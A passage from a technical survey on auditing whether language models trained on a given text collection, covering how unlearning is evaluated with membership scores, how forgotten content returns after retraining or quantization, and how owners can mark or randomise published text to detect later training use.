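Overshooting is a particular risk when the original trace is faint. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a single exposure raised a document's average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token. If unlearning lowered it by 0.1, the document would end up 0.078 below its level without the exposure, a shortfall about three and a half times as large as the original increase.

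### Membership scores after unlearning

Lee and colleagues built MUSE, a benchmark that compares unlearned models with retrained ones. For its news part, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on BBC articles published after the model's release. For its books part, they fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model on the Harry Potter novels, which had not been in its pretraining data. For each part, they also trained a model without the forget set, and they applied eight approximate unlearning methods to the model trained with it.

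Their privacy-leakage metric, PrivLeak, uses Min-K% to separate the forget set from held-out texts and compares the AUC with that of the retrained model:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

This AUC runs in the reverse of the usual direction, so it is close to 0 when the forget set clearly looks like training data. A negative PrivLeak therefore means too little unlearning and a positive one means too much. Values within 5% of zero are accepted.

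The table gives results for the news articles. Its AUCs are calculated from PrivLeak and the retrained model's published AUC of 0.47, then reversed so that values above 0.5 again mean that the forget set looks like training data. The second column measures how closely the model's continuation of a forgotten article matches the original wording, and the last column measures how well the model answers questions about the retained articles. Both use a scale from 0 to 100.

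| Model | Verbatim continuation | PrivLeak | AUC | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | −99.8% | above 0.99 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 0% | 0.53 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 4.9 | 108.1% | 0.02 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to original | 27.4 | −96.1% | 0.98 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.42 | 0.0 |
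| NPO, training on retain set | 1.2 | 105.8% | 0.03 | 40.5 |
| NPO, staying close to original | 26.9 | −95.8% | 0.98 | 45.4 |

The four variants that kept some of the model's knowledge all failed badly on membership. Two barely changed the scores, and the other two lowered the forgotten articles' scores so much that they ranked as less familiar than unseen articles in about 97% of pairs. Those two would have passed a one-sided test. Under the normal model, a two-sided pooled test would need only a few documents to detect any of the four. Plain gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model's AUC, but its model could no longer answer questions about the retained articles.

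Seven of the eight methods unlearned the Harry Potter novels too little, with PrivLeak between −24% and −58%. These figures all come from fine-tuning, which leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining.

Papers on more recent methods report better results. *GROM* (2026) introduces a method that edits the weights directly instead of training the model further, and reports a PrivLeak of −3.8% on the news articles. That is within the accepted range, but *EvoMU* (2026) warns that metrics based on Min-K% can vary widely between random samples of texts. A single value near zero is therefore weak evidence until somebody repeats the measurement on other samples.

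Some researchers still count every move away from member-like scores as an improvement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does this when evaluating methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, although it cautions against relying on membership scores alone. This approach cannot reveal over-unlearning. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) proposes that an unlearned model's scores should match those of a model that never saw the forget set, rather than be as low as possible.

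Whether unlearning appears to have worked also depends on the membership test. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 S on 1,300 examples and then unlearned some of them. The unlearning could appear successful under a weak test even when a stronger one still detected the examples. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two unlearning methods and found that the choice of test could change which one looked closer to retraining.

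### Testing the comparison on a retrained model

An AUC of 0.5 indicates successful unlearning only if a model retrained without the forget set would also score 0.5. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, checked this before evaluating any unlearning method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 texts, then repeated the training without the 200-text forget set. On arXiv abstracts, the retrained models had AUCs of 0.474 and 0.473, close enough to chance for a fair test. On book passages, the AUCs were 0.122 and 0.257, so even exact unlearning would have failed the test.

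The comparison passages came from a different group of books than the training passages. When the researchers replaced the comparison passages with unused ones from the same group as the training passages, the retrained Qwen model's AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They did not repeat this check on Llama. Before fine-tuning, the AUC on the books was about 0.46, so testing the base model would not have revealed the mismatch. It mattered only after the model had trained on the retained passages, which may be another case of the spillover seen in OLMo 2.

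Gulati and Wunder then required an unlearned model to pass three checks together:

- The AUC had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the forget set had to move at least half as far as it did under retraining, while the loss on the retain set hardly moved.
- Perplexity on retained and unseen texts could rise by at most 10%.

With Llama and the arXiv abstracts, none of the tested versions of gradient ascent, NPO or a teacher-student method passed. The researchers tried gradient ascent at seven strengths, and four gave an average AUC in the accepted range. However, all four damaged the model, multiplying its perplexity on retained texts by between 13 and 49 million. A model that predicts every text badly gives similar scores to unseen texts and the texts it was meant to forget, so the AUC can be at chance even if the developer has not selectively removed anything.

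The study covers only two small models, one kind of fine-tuning and particular settings, so it does not show that these families of methods must fail. Its tolerance is also loose for a corpus-level test. A method with a true AUC of 0.55 can pass, but under the normal model, a two-sided test with about 500 documents in each set would detect the remaining difference 80% of the time.

Ordinary updates can resemble partial unlearning. When Gulati and Wunder trained the Llama model on 200 new arXiv abstracts without deleting anything, the loss on the forget set rose 13% as much as it did under retraining. A small rise in loss is therefore not evidence that the developer honoured a deletion request.

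### Three claims that need different evidence

A developer who says that a model has forgotten a corpus may mean any of the following:

- **The content cannot be elicited.** The model does not reproduce the texts or answer questions about them when somebody prompts it.
- **The membership score is at chance.** A particular score does not separate the forgotten texts from comparable unseen ones.
- **Nobody can tell the model from a retrained one.** No available test on any input separates the two.

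In the news results from MUSE, NPO with training on the retain set almost eliminated verbatim continuation, but the model's membership scores revealed the forget set. The model retrained without the forgotten articles scored 20.8 on continuing them, because even a model that never saw an article will produce some of the same wording. A score near zero is therefore a sign of suppression, and an auditor should not take it as evidence that the model never trained on the articles.

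Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, give a theoretical reason why a membership score at chance is not enough to show that a text has been unlearned. Researchers usually set up a membership test on members and ordinary non-members, then apply it to unlearned texts, which are neither. Because the model was trained on these texts and then altered to unlearn them, its internal features for them can differ from its features for texts it never saw. Sun and colleagues show that this mismatch adds a term to the bound on the test's error, and that an auditor cannot observe the size of that term.

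The strongest of the claims is that the model matches one retrained without the texts. An auditor can disprove this by finding a test that distinguishes the two models, but cannot prove it. Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that the developer had deleted its copies of the texts or had never trained on them.

### Content that returns

Text that a model no longer produces may still be recoverable from its weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage of a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The model could then produce the passage again even though the new data did not contain it, an effect called benign relearning. The paper found that similar sentence structure in the new data contributed more to the recovery than a shared topic did.

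Recovery proves little without a control, because new training data can also help a model that never saw the content. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applied the same update to a model retrained without the facts and found that it also recovered some of them. The experiment used knowledge graph embeddings, but the same control is possible for language models. Only recovery beyond that of the retrained model is evidence of incomplete unlearning.

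In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used this control with Llama-3.2-1B and 400 TOFU questions. They measured how much each model's answers overlapped with the correct ones before and after retraining on the forgotten material. Many unlearned models regained the answers faster than a model that had never seen them. The resulting robustness score was 0.48, where 1 would mean unlearned models relearned no faster than the control.

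Quantization can also bring back unlearned content. To save memory, developers round each of a model's weights to one of $2^N$ values, where $N$ is the number of bits per weight. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that this rounding can erase the small changes unlearning makes to the weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.31 to 0.33 rounds to 0.3 both before and after. When unlearning moves weights by a fifth of the spacing, about four in five of them round to the same value as in the original model. The spacing is 16 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so more of the changes disappear.

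*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that a model retained 13% of its knowledge of the MUSE books after unlearning by gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model. After quantization, the figure rose to about 89%. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities are vulnerable to this effect because they tend to change its weights only slightly.

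How much forgotten content returns after quantization depends on the unlearning method and the task. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on MUSE after 4-bit quantization. On the news articles, verbatim continuation rose by 4.7 points to 5.8 and knowledge of the content by 9.4 points to 28.8, while on the books neither measure rose. All of these values are below those of Lee and colleagues' retrained models, so little forgotten content returned. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) and *QUAIL* also propose methods designed to survive quantization. In Dorna and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, answers did not generally recover after quantization, and the robustness score was 0.93.

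Quantizing a model after unlearning can change membership results as well as the content it produces. Dorna and colleagues cite a case in which PrivLeak indicated successful unlearning, but the result reversed after quantization. An auditor who has the weights can quantize them and rerun the pooled test, provided the auditor quantizes the reference model the same way and corrects for testing twice.

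### Traces of the unlearning itself

Unlearning may itself leave detectable traces in a model. Chen and colleagues applied the unlearning methods NPO and RMU to four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using questions about biological and cyber weapons as the forget set. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish each unlearned model from its original. The classifier reached over 90% accuracy in many cases, even on answers to unrelated questions, and was more accurate when it used the model's final activations instead of its text.

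An auditor could not easily repeat this on a commercial model, because the classifier learned from examples of both the original and unlearned models, and an outsider rarely has the original. The experiment shows that unlearning changed the models, but without a retrained model for comparison, it does not show that unlearning left traces that retraining would have avoided. A positive result also would not identify the corpus, because a developer can suppress a subject for safety reasons without having trained on any particular collection about it.

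In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) examined 258 unlearned models and identified forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA*, a manuscript version of the study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the main test. The researchers made Llama 2 7B forget one question and its answer, then tried to pick that question out of five candidates.

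With access to the weights, the researchers compared the size of each question's loss gradient in the layers that unlearning had altered with its size in the other layers. This identified the unlearned question 99% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gradient size alone was right in 35% to 41% of cases, and the loss alone in no more than about 23%. The near-perfect result therefore depends on knowing which layers the developer altered. It also comes from unlearning a single question over hundreds of passes, although the signal grew stronger when the researchers unlearned up to 20 questions.

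Identifying deleted texts is much easier with the developer's earlier checkpoint. Gulati and Wunder compared each text's loss before and after exact retraining, which separated deleted from retained texts with an AUC above 0.99 in every setting. But if only one text in 101 had been deleted, between 37% and 79% of the texts flagged by their two best detectors would be actual deletions. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that comparing the two versions of a model revealed more about membership than testing the original alone. A regulator who can demand both checkpoints could check whether a deletion took place, but an ordinary customer could not.

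### Pooled tests and larger corpora

No published study seems to have run dataset inference on a corpus that a developer had unlearned. In the closest work, Sun and colleagues treat the model's features for the forget set as a mixture of member and non-member features, and estimate the non-member share $\rho$ for the set as a whole. If a feature averages 0 for members, 1 for non-members and 0.7 for the forget set, $\rho$ is 0.7. They resample the forget set to show how uncertain the estimate is.

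This uses the whole collection, as a pooled test does, but it limits $\rho$ to values between 0 and 1. If over-unlearning moved the average in the example to 1.4, the best fit would be $\rho = 1$, which means complete forgetting. The auditor would still need a two-sided test to detect the over-unlearning.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) pools the evidence with a statistical test that compares an unlearned model's distribution of scores with that of a model trained only on the retain set. It counts a p-value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting. An outside auditor would need the retain-only model to run this test. A high p-value may also mean only that there were too few examples to detect a difference. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, 1% of its 4,000. Under the normal model, a two-sided t-test with 40 independent examples in each group reaches 80% power only if the AUC is at least 0.67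 or at most 0.33.

The forget sets in these studies are small next to a publisher's archive. TOFU has about 150,000 tokens in total. MUSE's news set has 800,000, and Lee and colleagues extended it to 3.3 million to test how the unlearning methods scaled. They give the size of the Harry Potter set as 1.1 million tokens in one table and 3.3 million in another. Even 3.3 million tokens is less than a millionth of the 4 trillion in OLMo 2's first training stage. The models lost more of their other knowledge as the forget set grew, and also when the researchers unlearned four sets of 800,000 tokens one after another.

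*Hubble* (2025) provides a set of models for studying unlearning after pretraining. Researchers pretrained the models with and without randomly chosen extra texts, some inserted many times. The models without the insertions can stand in for retrained ones, and the random choice provides a fair held-out set. The set already serves as a benchmark for membership inference and unlearning, so researchers could unlearn some of the inserted texts and run a two-sided pooled test on the resulting model.

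## Tests designed to withstand rewriting and later training

Few owners have a fair held-out set, and rewriting or later training weakens the evidence they can gather. Researchers have responded by generating held-out sets, having owners mark their texts before release, and looking for traces that depend less on the original wording.

### Generating the held-out set

The blog experiment in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* shows that even a small mismatch between the held-out set and the suspect data can cause false positives. The researchers shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger before dividing them, then fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of the posts. Ordinary dataset inference still flagged unused posts as training data every time, with p-values of 0.002 or lower, although a text classifier could hardly tell them from the held-out posts (AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59).

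Part of the problem was probably that the test treated several passages from one post as independent evidence, although they share a topic. Reshuffling whole posts between the two sets would account for this. The researchers instead used the artificial held-out set described earlier, in which a model writes new endings for the owner's texts. They limited the passages to 64 tokens and had a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B write endings for 2,000 of them. They used half of the resulting pairs of real and generated endings to train the two classifiers and the other half to compare them. The text classifier uses only the words, while the combined classifier also uses the suspect model's membership scores.

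Let $c$ be the probability a classifier gives that a text is generated. For a generated ending $g_i$ and the real ending $r_i$, the test uses

$$D_i = \big[c_{\text{comb}}(g_i) - c_{\text{comb}}(r_i)\big] - \big[c_{\text{text}}(g_i) - c_{\text{text}}(r_i)\big]$$

If the text classifier gives 0.54 and 0.48 and the combined classifier gives 0.60 and 0.44, $D_i$ is (0.60 − 0.44) − (0.54 − 0.48) = 0.10. A t-test then checks whether the average $D_i$ is above zero.

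The generated endings have to be very close to the real ones. When GPT-4 paraphrased the passages instead, the text classifier recognised the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, so the membership scores could not improve on it. With the fine-tuned generator, the AUC was 0.52.

The method also allows only positive weights for the membership scores. This is because generated text is often simpler than human writing, and a linear model with unrestricted weights could wrongly count that difference as evidence of training. But the restriction prevents the test from detecting unlearning that went too far.

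On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile, the test detected the training text of all 16 subsets examined, with p-values of 0.04 or lower. It flagged none of the unused text at the 5% level. It was also correct for Wikipedia and Common Crawl text on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. The p-value was 0.01 for the blogger's posts used in fine-tuning and 0.13 for the unused ones.

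### What an imperfect correction leaves behind

The detailed results on unused text are less reassuring than the researchers' summary. They write that all the p-values for unused subsets were above 0.1, but their table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. Two larger Pythia models gave p-values of 0.05 for unused legal texts. The researchers also removed a different share of outliers for each model size, from 1% to 20%, and an auditor would have to choose this share before seeing the result.

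The combined classifier did better than the text classifier on several unused subsets, where there was no membership to detect. On StackExchange posts, its AUC was 0.550, compared with 0.530 for the text classifier. The text classifier is a two-layer network trained on 2,000 short texts. The suspect model models language far better, so its scores can reveal that a text is artificial when the text classifier misses it. When this happens, some bias remains after the correction.

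A leftover bias of only 0.05 standard deviations would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test to about 30% with 1,000 documents in each set, and to 72% with 4,000. In one of the researchers' checks, the p-value for unused text fell from 0.41 with 3,000 samples to 0.25 with 4,000. Chance could explain the drop, but a leftover bias would also lower the p-value as samples are added. A control run on a model that never used the collection would help reveal such a bias.

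The experiments did not include rewritten training text or later training on other material. Even without these, the signal was weak. On Wikipedia, the combined classifier's advantage was less than 0.01 in AUC (p = 0.04), so even a modest loss of signal could hide real use of the corpus. Zarzecki and colleagues' poor results with this method also suggest that small owners should not rely on it alone.

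### Why a random choice can replace the held-out set

An owner who has not yet released a text can avoid searching for comparable documents. The owner can write two equally good versions of each article, flip a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other secret. If the developer never trained on the published versions, the coin flips cannot have influenced the model, so each published version has a 50% chance of getting the higher membership score of its pair, whatever the model learned elsewhere.

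With $n$ articles of $m$ versions each, the number of articles whose published version ranks first follows a binomial distribution under the null hypothesis. If it ranks first in $k$ of them, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\left(\frac1m\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{n-j}$$

If 200 articles each have two versions and the published one wins 120 times, the p-value is about 0.003. Age, topic, style and spillover from related texts cannot bias this test, because the coin flip gives each version the same chance of publication. The owner's randomisation also fixes the false-positive rate for the disputed text, which meets Zhang, Das and colleagues' objection that auditors cannot measure it.

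The owner must not disclose the secret versions and should deposit a record of the random choices with a third party before publication. Without that record, a developer could claim that the owner chose which versions to call published after seeing the model's scores. A positive result doesn't show where the developer obtained the text, since every faithful reprint carries the same mark.

### Marking text with rarer words

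*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) marks a text by making some of its words harder to predict. It picks the five rarest words in each sentence, measured by $-\log_2 p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is the word's frequency in the language. It replaces each with an even rarer synonym if a suitable one exists, so "quick" might become "speedy". It leaves names and words such as "the" unchanged. Training can raise the probability of an unusual word more than that of an obvious one.

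They fine-tuned several models on marked and unmarked texts and scored them with Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that measures how many standard deviations a token's log-probability lies from the average over all possible next tokens. The table gives the AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The number of documents each set needs for 80% power is calculated from the normal model.

| Source | AUC, unmarked | AUC, marked | Documents, unmarked | Documents, marked |
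|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.691 | 0.948 | 25 | 3 |
| Court opinions | 0.677 | 0.833 | 30 | 7 |
| Wikipedia | 0.655 | 0.745 | 39 | 15 |
| Emails | 0.656 | 0.723 | 39 | 18 |

In a direct test on books with a Llama model, the average p-value fell below 0.05 with six texts in each group when the texts were marked, and with 40 when they were unmarked. Books showed the largest gain, so the other rows are a safer guide.

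The mark makes training easier to detect, but a fixed rule chooses the substitutions, so German and colleagues still need marked texts that the developer did not use for comparison. An owner could also flip a coin for each suitable word, record the results and test whether the model is more likely to produce the published words than the rejected ones.

The researchers also trained a model on marked books after replacing random words with synonyms, as a developer unaware of the mark might do. The AUC on the marked originals fell by 2% with Min-K%++ and by up to 6% with other scores. Replacing random words changes the text much less than rewriting every sentence. A rewriter who knew the marking scheme could cancel its benefit.

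In three experiments, the researchers trained a model on books and then on other material. The last column shows how much of the effect size, calculated from the AUCs, remained after the later training.

| Model and later training | Unmarked AUC | Marked AUC | Effect size kept, unmarked / marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, emails | 0.873 → 0.762 | 0.970 → 0.867 | 62% / 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, emails | 0.790 → 0.726 | 0.969 → 0.906 | 75% / 71% |
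| Pythia 410M, instruction tuning | 0.873 → 0.821 | 0.970 → 0.937 | 81% / 81% |

German and colleagues conclude that marked text resists later training better than unmarked text. Measured by effect size, the traces of both fade at about the same rate, but marked text stays easier to detect because its trace was stronger at the start.

### Choosing among paraphrases

Replacing five words in every sentence can damage a text. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, propose publishing a complete paraphrase instead. Their method, SPECTRA, works as follows:

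1. A large language model writes ten paraphrases of each document.
2. A separate scoring model that has not trained on the documents computes the Min-K%++ score of the original and of every paraphrase.
3. The owner draws one paraphrase at random, strongly favouring those that score close to the original, publishes it and keeps the original private.
4. To test a suspect model, the auditor divides the published version's score by the original's. The auditor computes the same ratio with the scoring model and compares the two ratios across all documents in a paired t-test.

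The scores are negative and rise towards zero with training. If both versions score −1.00 before training and the published version scores −0.90 afterwards, the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

Shetty and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on marked collections mixed with five billion tokens of other text. Three collections had 500 documents each, and a fourth, a set of scientific papers called PeS2o, had 216. Based on the researchers' token counts, each collection made up 0.001% to 0.003% of the training text, slightly more than they state. The table gives the p-values for their method and for a simpler variant that publishes one of the ten paraphrases at random.

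| Source | SPECTRA, trained | SPECTRA, not trained | Random paraphrase, trained | Random paraphrase, not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | $10^{-17}$ | 0.02 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.0008 |
| Wikipedia | $4\times10^{-19}$ | 0.02 | $5\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00002 |
| Hacker News | $3\times10^{-60}$ | 0.59 | $4\times10^{-27}$ | 0.10 |
| PeS2o | $2\times10^{-12}$ | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

SPECTRA got all eight cases right at Shetty and colleagues' threshold of 0.0001, and 100 to 150 documents were enough. In the same setting, with five billion tokens of other text, ordinary scores had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.56 for single documents. With 500 million tokens of other text, the AUCs were 0.63 to 0.85, so dilution removed most of their signal.

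The test is weakest on the untrained model, where three of the four p-values are below 0.05, a result that would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials. The test assumes that the suspect model and the scoring model would give the same ratio if the developer hadn't used the text, but two models can differ in how they judge machine paraphrases of human writing. If that difference is constant, the unused PubMed and Wikipedia collections would cross even the strict threshold with about 2,000 documents, and PeS2o with about 400.

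The random variant had the same problem and wrongly flagged unused Wikipedia text. Drawing the paraphrase at random doesn't help if the test then compares it with the human original. The test has to compare it with the paraphrases the owner could have published instead. An owner using SPECTRA could keep all ten paraphrases, repeat the draw thousands of times with the same probabilities, and check how often a redrawn set scores as high as the published one. This test would need no scoring model during verification, but it would lose power wherever one paraphrase was almost certain to be drawn.

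Shetty and colleagues also tested STAMP, an earlier method in which the owner rephrases each document several times, publishes one version and keeps the others for comparison. At the 5% level, STAMP detected two of the four collections used in training and wrongly flagged one unused collection. STAMP was much less sensitive than SPECTRA in this experiment. However, its p-values don't depend on a second model behaving like the first, as long as the owner picks the published version at random.

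### How rewriting and deduplication affect marks

A developer's rewrite may damage a mark in the wording more than it damages an ordinary membership score. Ordinary scores can still respond to names, dates and the course of events, as Ertan and colleagues showed. In a random-choice test, the secret version contains the same facts as the published one, so a model's familiarity with those facts raises both scores and cancels out. The test therefore depends on the published version's particular words, most of which the rewrite may have replaced. The rate of false alarms stays controlled, but the test can miss real use.

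The experiments on SPECTRA and LexiMark don't measure how much of a mark is lost under full rewriting. An owner who expects such rewriting should mark as many documents as possible, because even a mark that survives in only a few phrases shifts the scores slightly.

Deduplication should do little harm to a collection with only one marked version of each document, since the developer would find no duplicates to delete. It is a greater threat to marks that repeat the same text. In another approach that Shetty and colleagues describe, the owner inserts a random string into many documents so that the model memorises it. A developer that removes repeated passages would delete most copies of the string. The string would also look odd to readers.

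An unmarked copy elsewhere on the web can also weaken the test. Changing five evenly spaced words in a 20-word sentence leaves no run of five words unchanged, so deduplication would treat the marked and unmarked copies as different documents and keep both. If the test uses the unmarked text as its secret version, training on that text narrows the gap.

### Marks carried by facts

A mark made of information rather than specific wording could survive a complete rewrite. German and colleagues describe work in which owners publish documents about invented people or things and later question the model about them, a test that requires only the model's answers. They say such marks can be detected after post-training but give no detection rates. Resistance to paraphrasing would have to be measured separately.

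An owner can also test for training with randomly chosen fictional facts. Suppose the owner writes a page about an invented engineer and draws her birthplace at random from 20 towns. A model that never trained on the page names the right town with probability at most 1/20, even if it always guesses the same one. With three such facts drawn independently, the chance of three correct answers is at most 1 in 8,000. The facts would survive a faithful paraphrase but not a rewrite that removes names and places.

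Few newspapers could print false facts in a real article. A newspaper could put them on a separate page, but a positive result would then show only that the developer trained on that page or on something derived from it. The developer might have left out the rest of the archive.

Planted marks don't help with text that is already public. A newspaper that starts marking its articles today can test for the use of future ones, but unmarked copies of its archive remain in old web crawls. Marking also has editorial drawbacks. On Hacker News posts, SPECTRA's paraphrases scored 0.76 on a measure of preserved meaning, slightly below the 0.78 typical of human paraphrases, and sometimes lost the structure of a conversation. A novelist is unlikely to accept paraphrases or five substitutions per sentence.

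### Training the suspect model to reconstruct a text

For text released without marks, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, try to draw out traces that a fixed model does not show. They continue training a copy of the suspect model and measure which texts it learns to reconstruct:

1. The auditor gives the model the opening of each candidate text and samples several continuations, usually 32.
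2. Each continuation earns a reward for its overlap with the true ending or with one of seven endings from other candidates, whichever fits best.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded continuations more probable, and the auditor repeats the process for 30 to 200 steps.
4. The auditor samples new continuations. Their overlap with the true ending is the membership score.

The seven other endings are needed because rewarding only the true one could teach the model to reproduce texts it was never trained on. A variant called ADRA+ gives the true ending more weight when an ordinary score already suggests that the text was in the training data.

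In the fairest test, Yin and colleagues randomly divided olympiad mathematics problems into members and non-members. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 on the members, in either their original wording or paraphrase, and tested it on the original wording. The reference loss compares Tulu 2 with Llama 2, the model it was built from. The last column is calculated from the normal model.

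| Score | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on paraphrases | Documents needed after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRA+ | 0.705 | 0.685 | 27 |
| Reference loss | 0.703 | 0.601 | 95 |
| Sampling without further training | 0.595 | 0.582 | 145 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.602 | 0.529 | about 1,200 |

When the developer used the original wording, the extra training in ADRA+ gave it no advantage over a test based on a good reference model. After paraphrasing, the reference-model test performed much worse, while ADRA+ performed almost as well as before. This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can recover much of the signal that ordinary scores lose when text is rewritten.

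The evidence is still limited. Each run used 64 problems, so an AUC has a standard error of about 0.07, though averaging several runs reduces this somewhat. The paraphrases also left most formulas unchanged, which helps overlap scores, so prose would be a harder test.

Other results are difficult to interpret because members and non-members came from different years. ADRA+ had an AUC of 0.924 on arXiv papers from Olmo 3's pretraining data, but the members dated from 2023 or earlier and all the non-members from 2025 or later. Min-K%++ scored 0.374 on the same papers, so far below the chance level of 0.5 that the groups must have differed in something besides membership. With paraphrased test papers, ADRA+ still scored 0.903. Olmo 3 had trained on the original papers, so this result shows that ADRA+ can work when the auditor's copy differs from the training text.

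The Wikipedia comparison is somewhat fairer because the benchmark pairs older and newer versions of the same articles. ADRA+ reached 0.606 on the original wording and 0.566 on paraphrases, while the best ordinary score on the originals was 0.506. Under the normal model, a test on the paraphrases would need more than 200 articles in each set.

Yin and colleagues did not pool the candidates' scores. An ordinary t-test on pooled scores would be questionable because one training run changes the model for all the candidates, so their scores are not independent. Reshuffling the labels "suspect" and "held-out" would still give a valid p-value if the two sets are comparable, since the training treats them alike. The auditor needs the model's weights and substantial computing power; the experiments ran on eight high-end graphics processors.

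An auditor who can see only generated text can sample from the model without training it further, which takes less compute. This method's AUC in the olympiad experiment was low but barely changed after paraphrasing. Pooling its scores over 145 problems in each set would give a black-box form of dataset inference, although nobody has measured the false-positive rate on this material.

### Comparing the model's output with the collection

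*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses only generated text. It tests whether the model's output as a whole resembles the owner's collection in subject and vocabulary, rather than whether the model has learned particular documents.

The auditor starts with nearly empty prompts, because questions taken from the collection could lead any model to imitate it. The auditor then varies the answers slightly and turns them into new prompts to obtain a wider sample. To find the words typical of a dataset $D$, the method compares each word's frequency $f_D(w)$ with its frequency in general language, $f_L(w)$:

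$$r(w) = \sqrt{f_D(w)}\,\log\frac{f_D(w)}{f_L(w)}$$

The test computes a measure of shared meaning, $m$, and a measure of difference in vocabulary, $\gamma$, from these values. The final similarity is $m / e^{k\gamma}$, where $k$ sets the weight given to the difference in vocabulary. The auditor reports that the corpus was used if the lower end of a confidence interval for this similarity is above a threshold.

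Huang and colleagues first checked the measure by comparing datasets directly. For a collection of medical conversations, the similarity was 0.990 with another part of the same collection, 0.966 with a paraphrased version and 0.587 with medical conversations written by ChatGPT. When they fine-tuned a model on the collection, telltale words such as "ChatDoctor" still appeared in the output after the training data had been paraphrased, and even after the model's knowledge had been distilled into a second model. A dataset's house style can therefore help identify it even if nobody intended it to. Huang and colleagues report that the full audit remained reliable after both paraphrasing and distillation.

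These similarity scores are not error rates, and the threshold of 0.6 is only 0.013 above 0.587. ChatGPT's conversations are also an easier comparison than conversations from another clinic's website would be.

A more basic problem with using similarity as evidence is that documents outside the audited set can closely resemble it. Other Delaware court judgments had a similarity of 0.853 with the Delaware judgments in the audited set, although the two sets shared no documents, so a developer that trained only on the other judgments could get a positive result. Dataset inference uses a held-out set to subtract this kind of resemblance. The confidence interval doesn't account for the chance that an independent source is written in the same way, because it covers only variation between samples. The method is best suited to disputes over a distinctive private collection. It suits only fine-tuning,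 because a pretrained model's output reflects thousands of sources and one archive would hardly affect it.

### Choosing a test

The tests differ most in the access they need and in what protects a developer from a false accusation.

| Test | Access to the model | Work before release | Protection against false positives | Developer actions covered by the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated held-out set | Token probabilities | None | Correction by a text classifier | Deduplication |
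| Rarer synonyms | Token probabilities | Marking the text | Marked texts known to be unused | Random synonym changes, further pretraining, instruction tuning |
| Selected paraphrases | Token probabilities | Paraphrasing, keeping the originals | Scoring model and strict threshold | Dilution in five billion tokens |
| Active reconstruction | Weights | None | Comparable unused texts | Paraphrasing |
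| Output similarity | Generated text | None | Similarity threshold | Paraphrasing, distillation |

For new text, an owner can best protect against false positives by choosing between versions at random and recording the choice. This can be combined with either kind of wording mark. For older text, the best test depends on what the auditor can access. If the auditor has the weights and a suitable held-out set, active reconstruction is worth trying when the developer may have paraphrased the collection. An auditor with token probabilities but no held-out set can generate one and repeat the test on a control model. Output similarity is more useful for deciding whether to demand more access than for proving that the collection was used.

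An auditor may want to run several tests, because each responds to different traces. Reporting only the smallest p-value would be misleading, however, because five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the level by five, to 1% per test, keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, but it does not correct for a biased comparison within a test.
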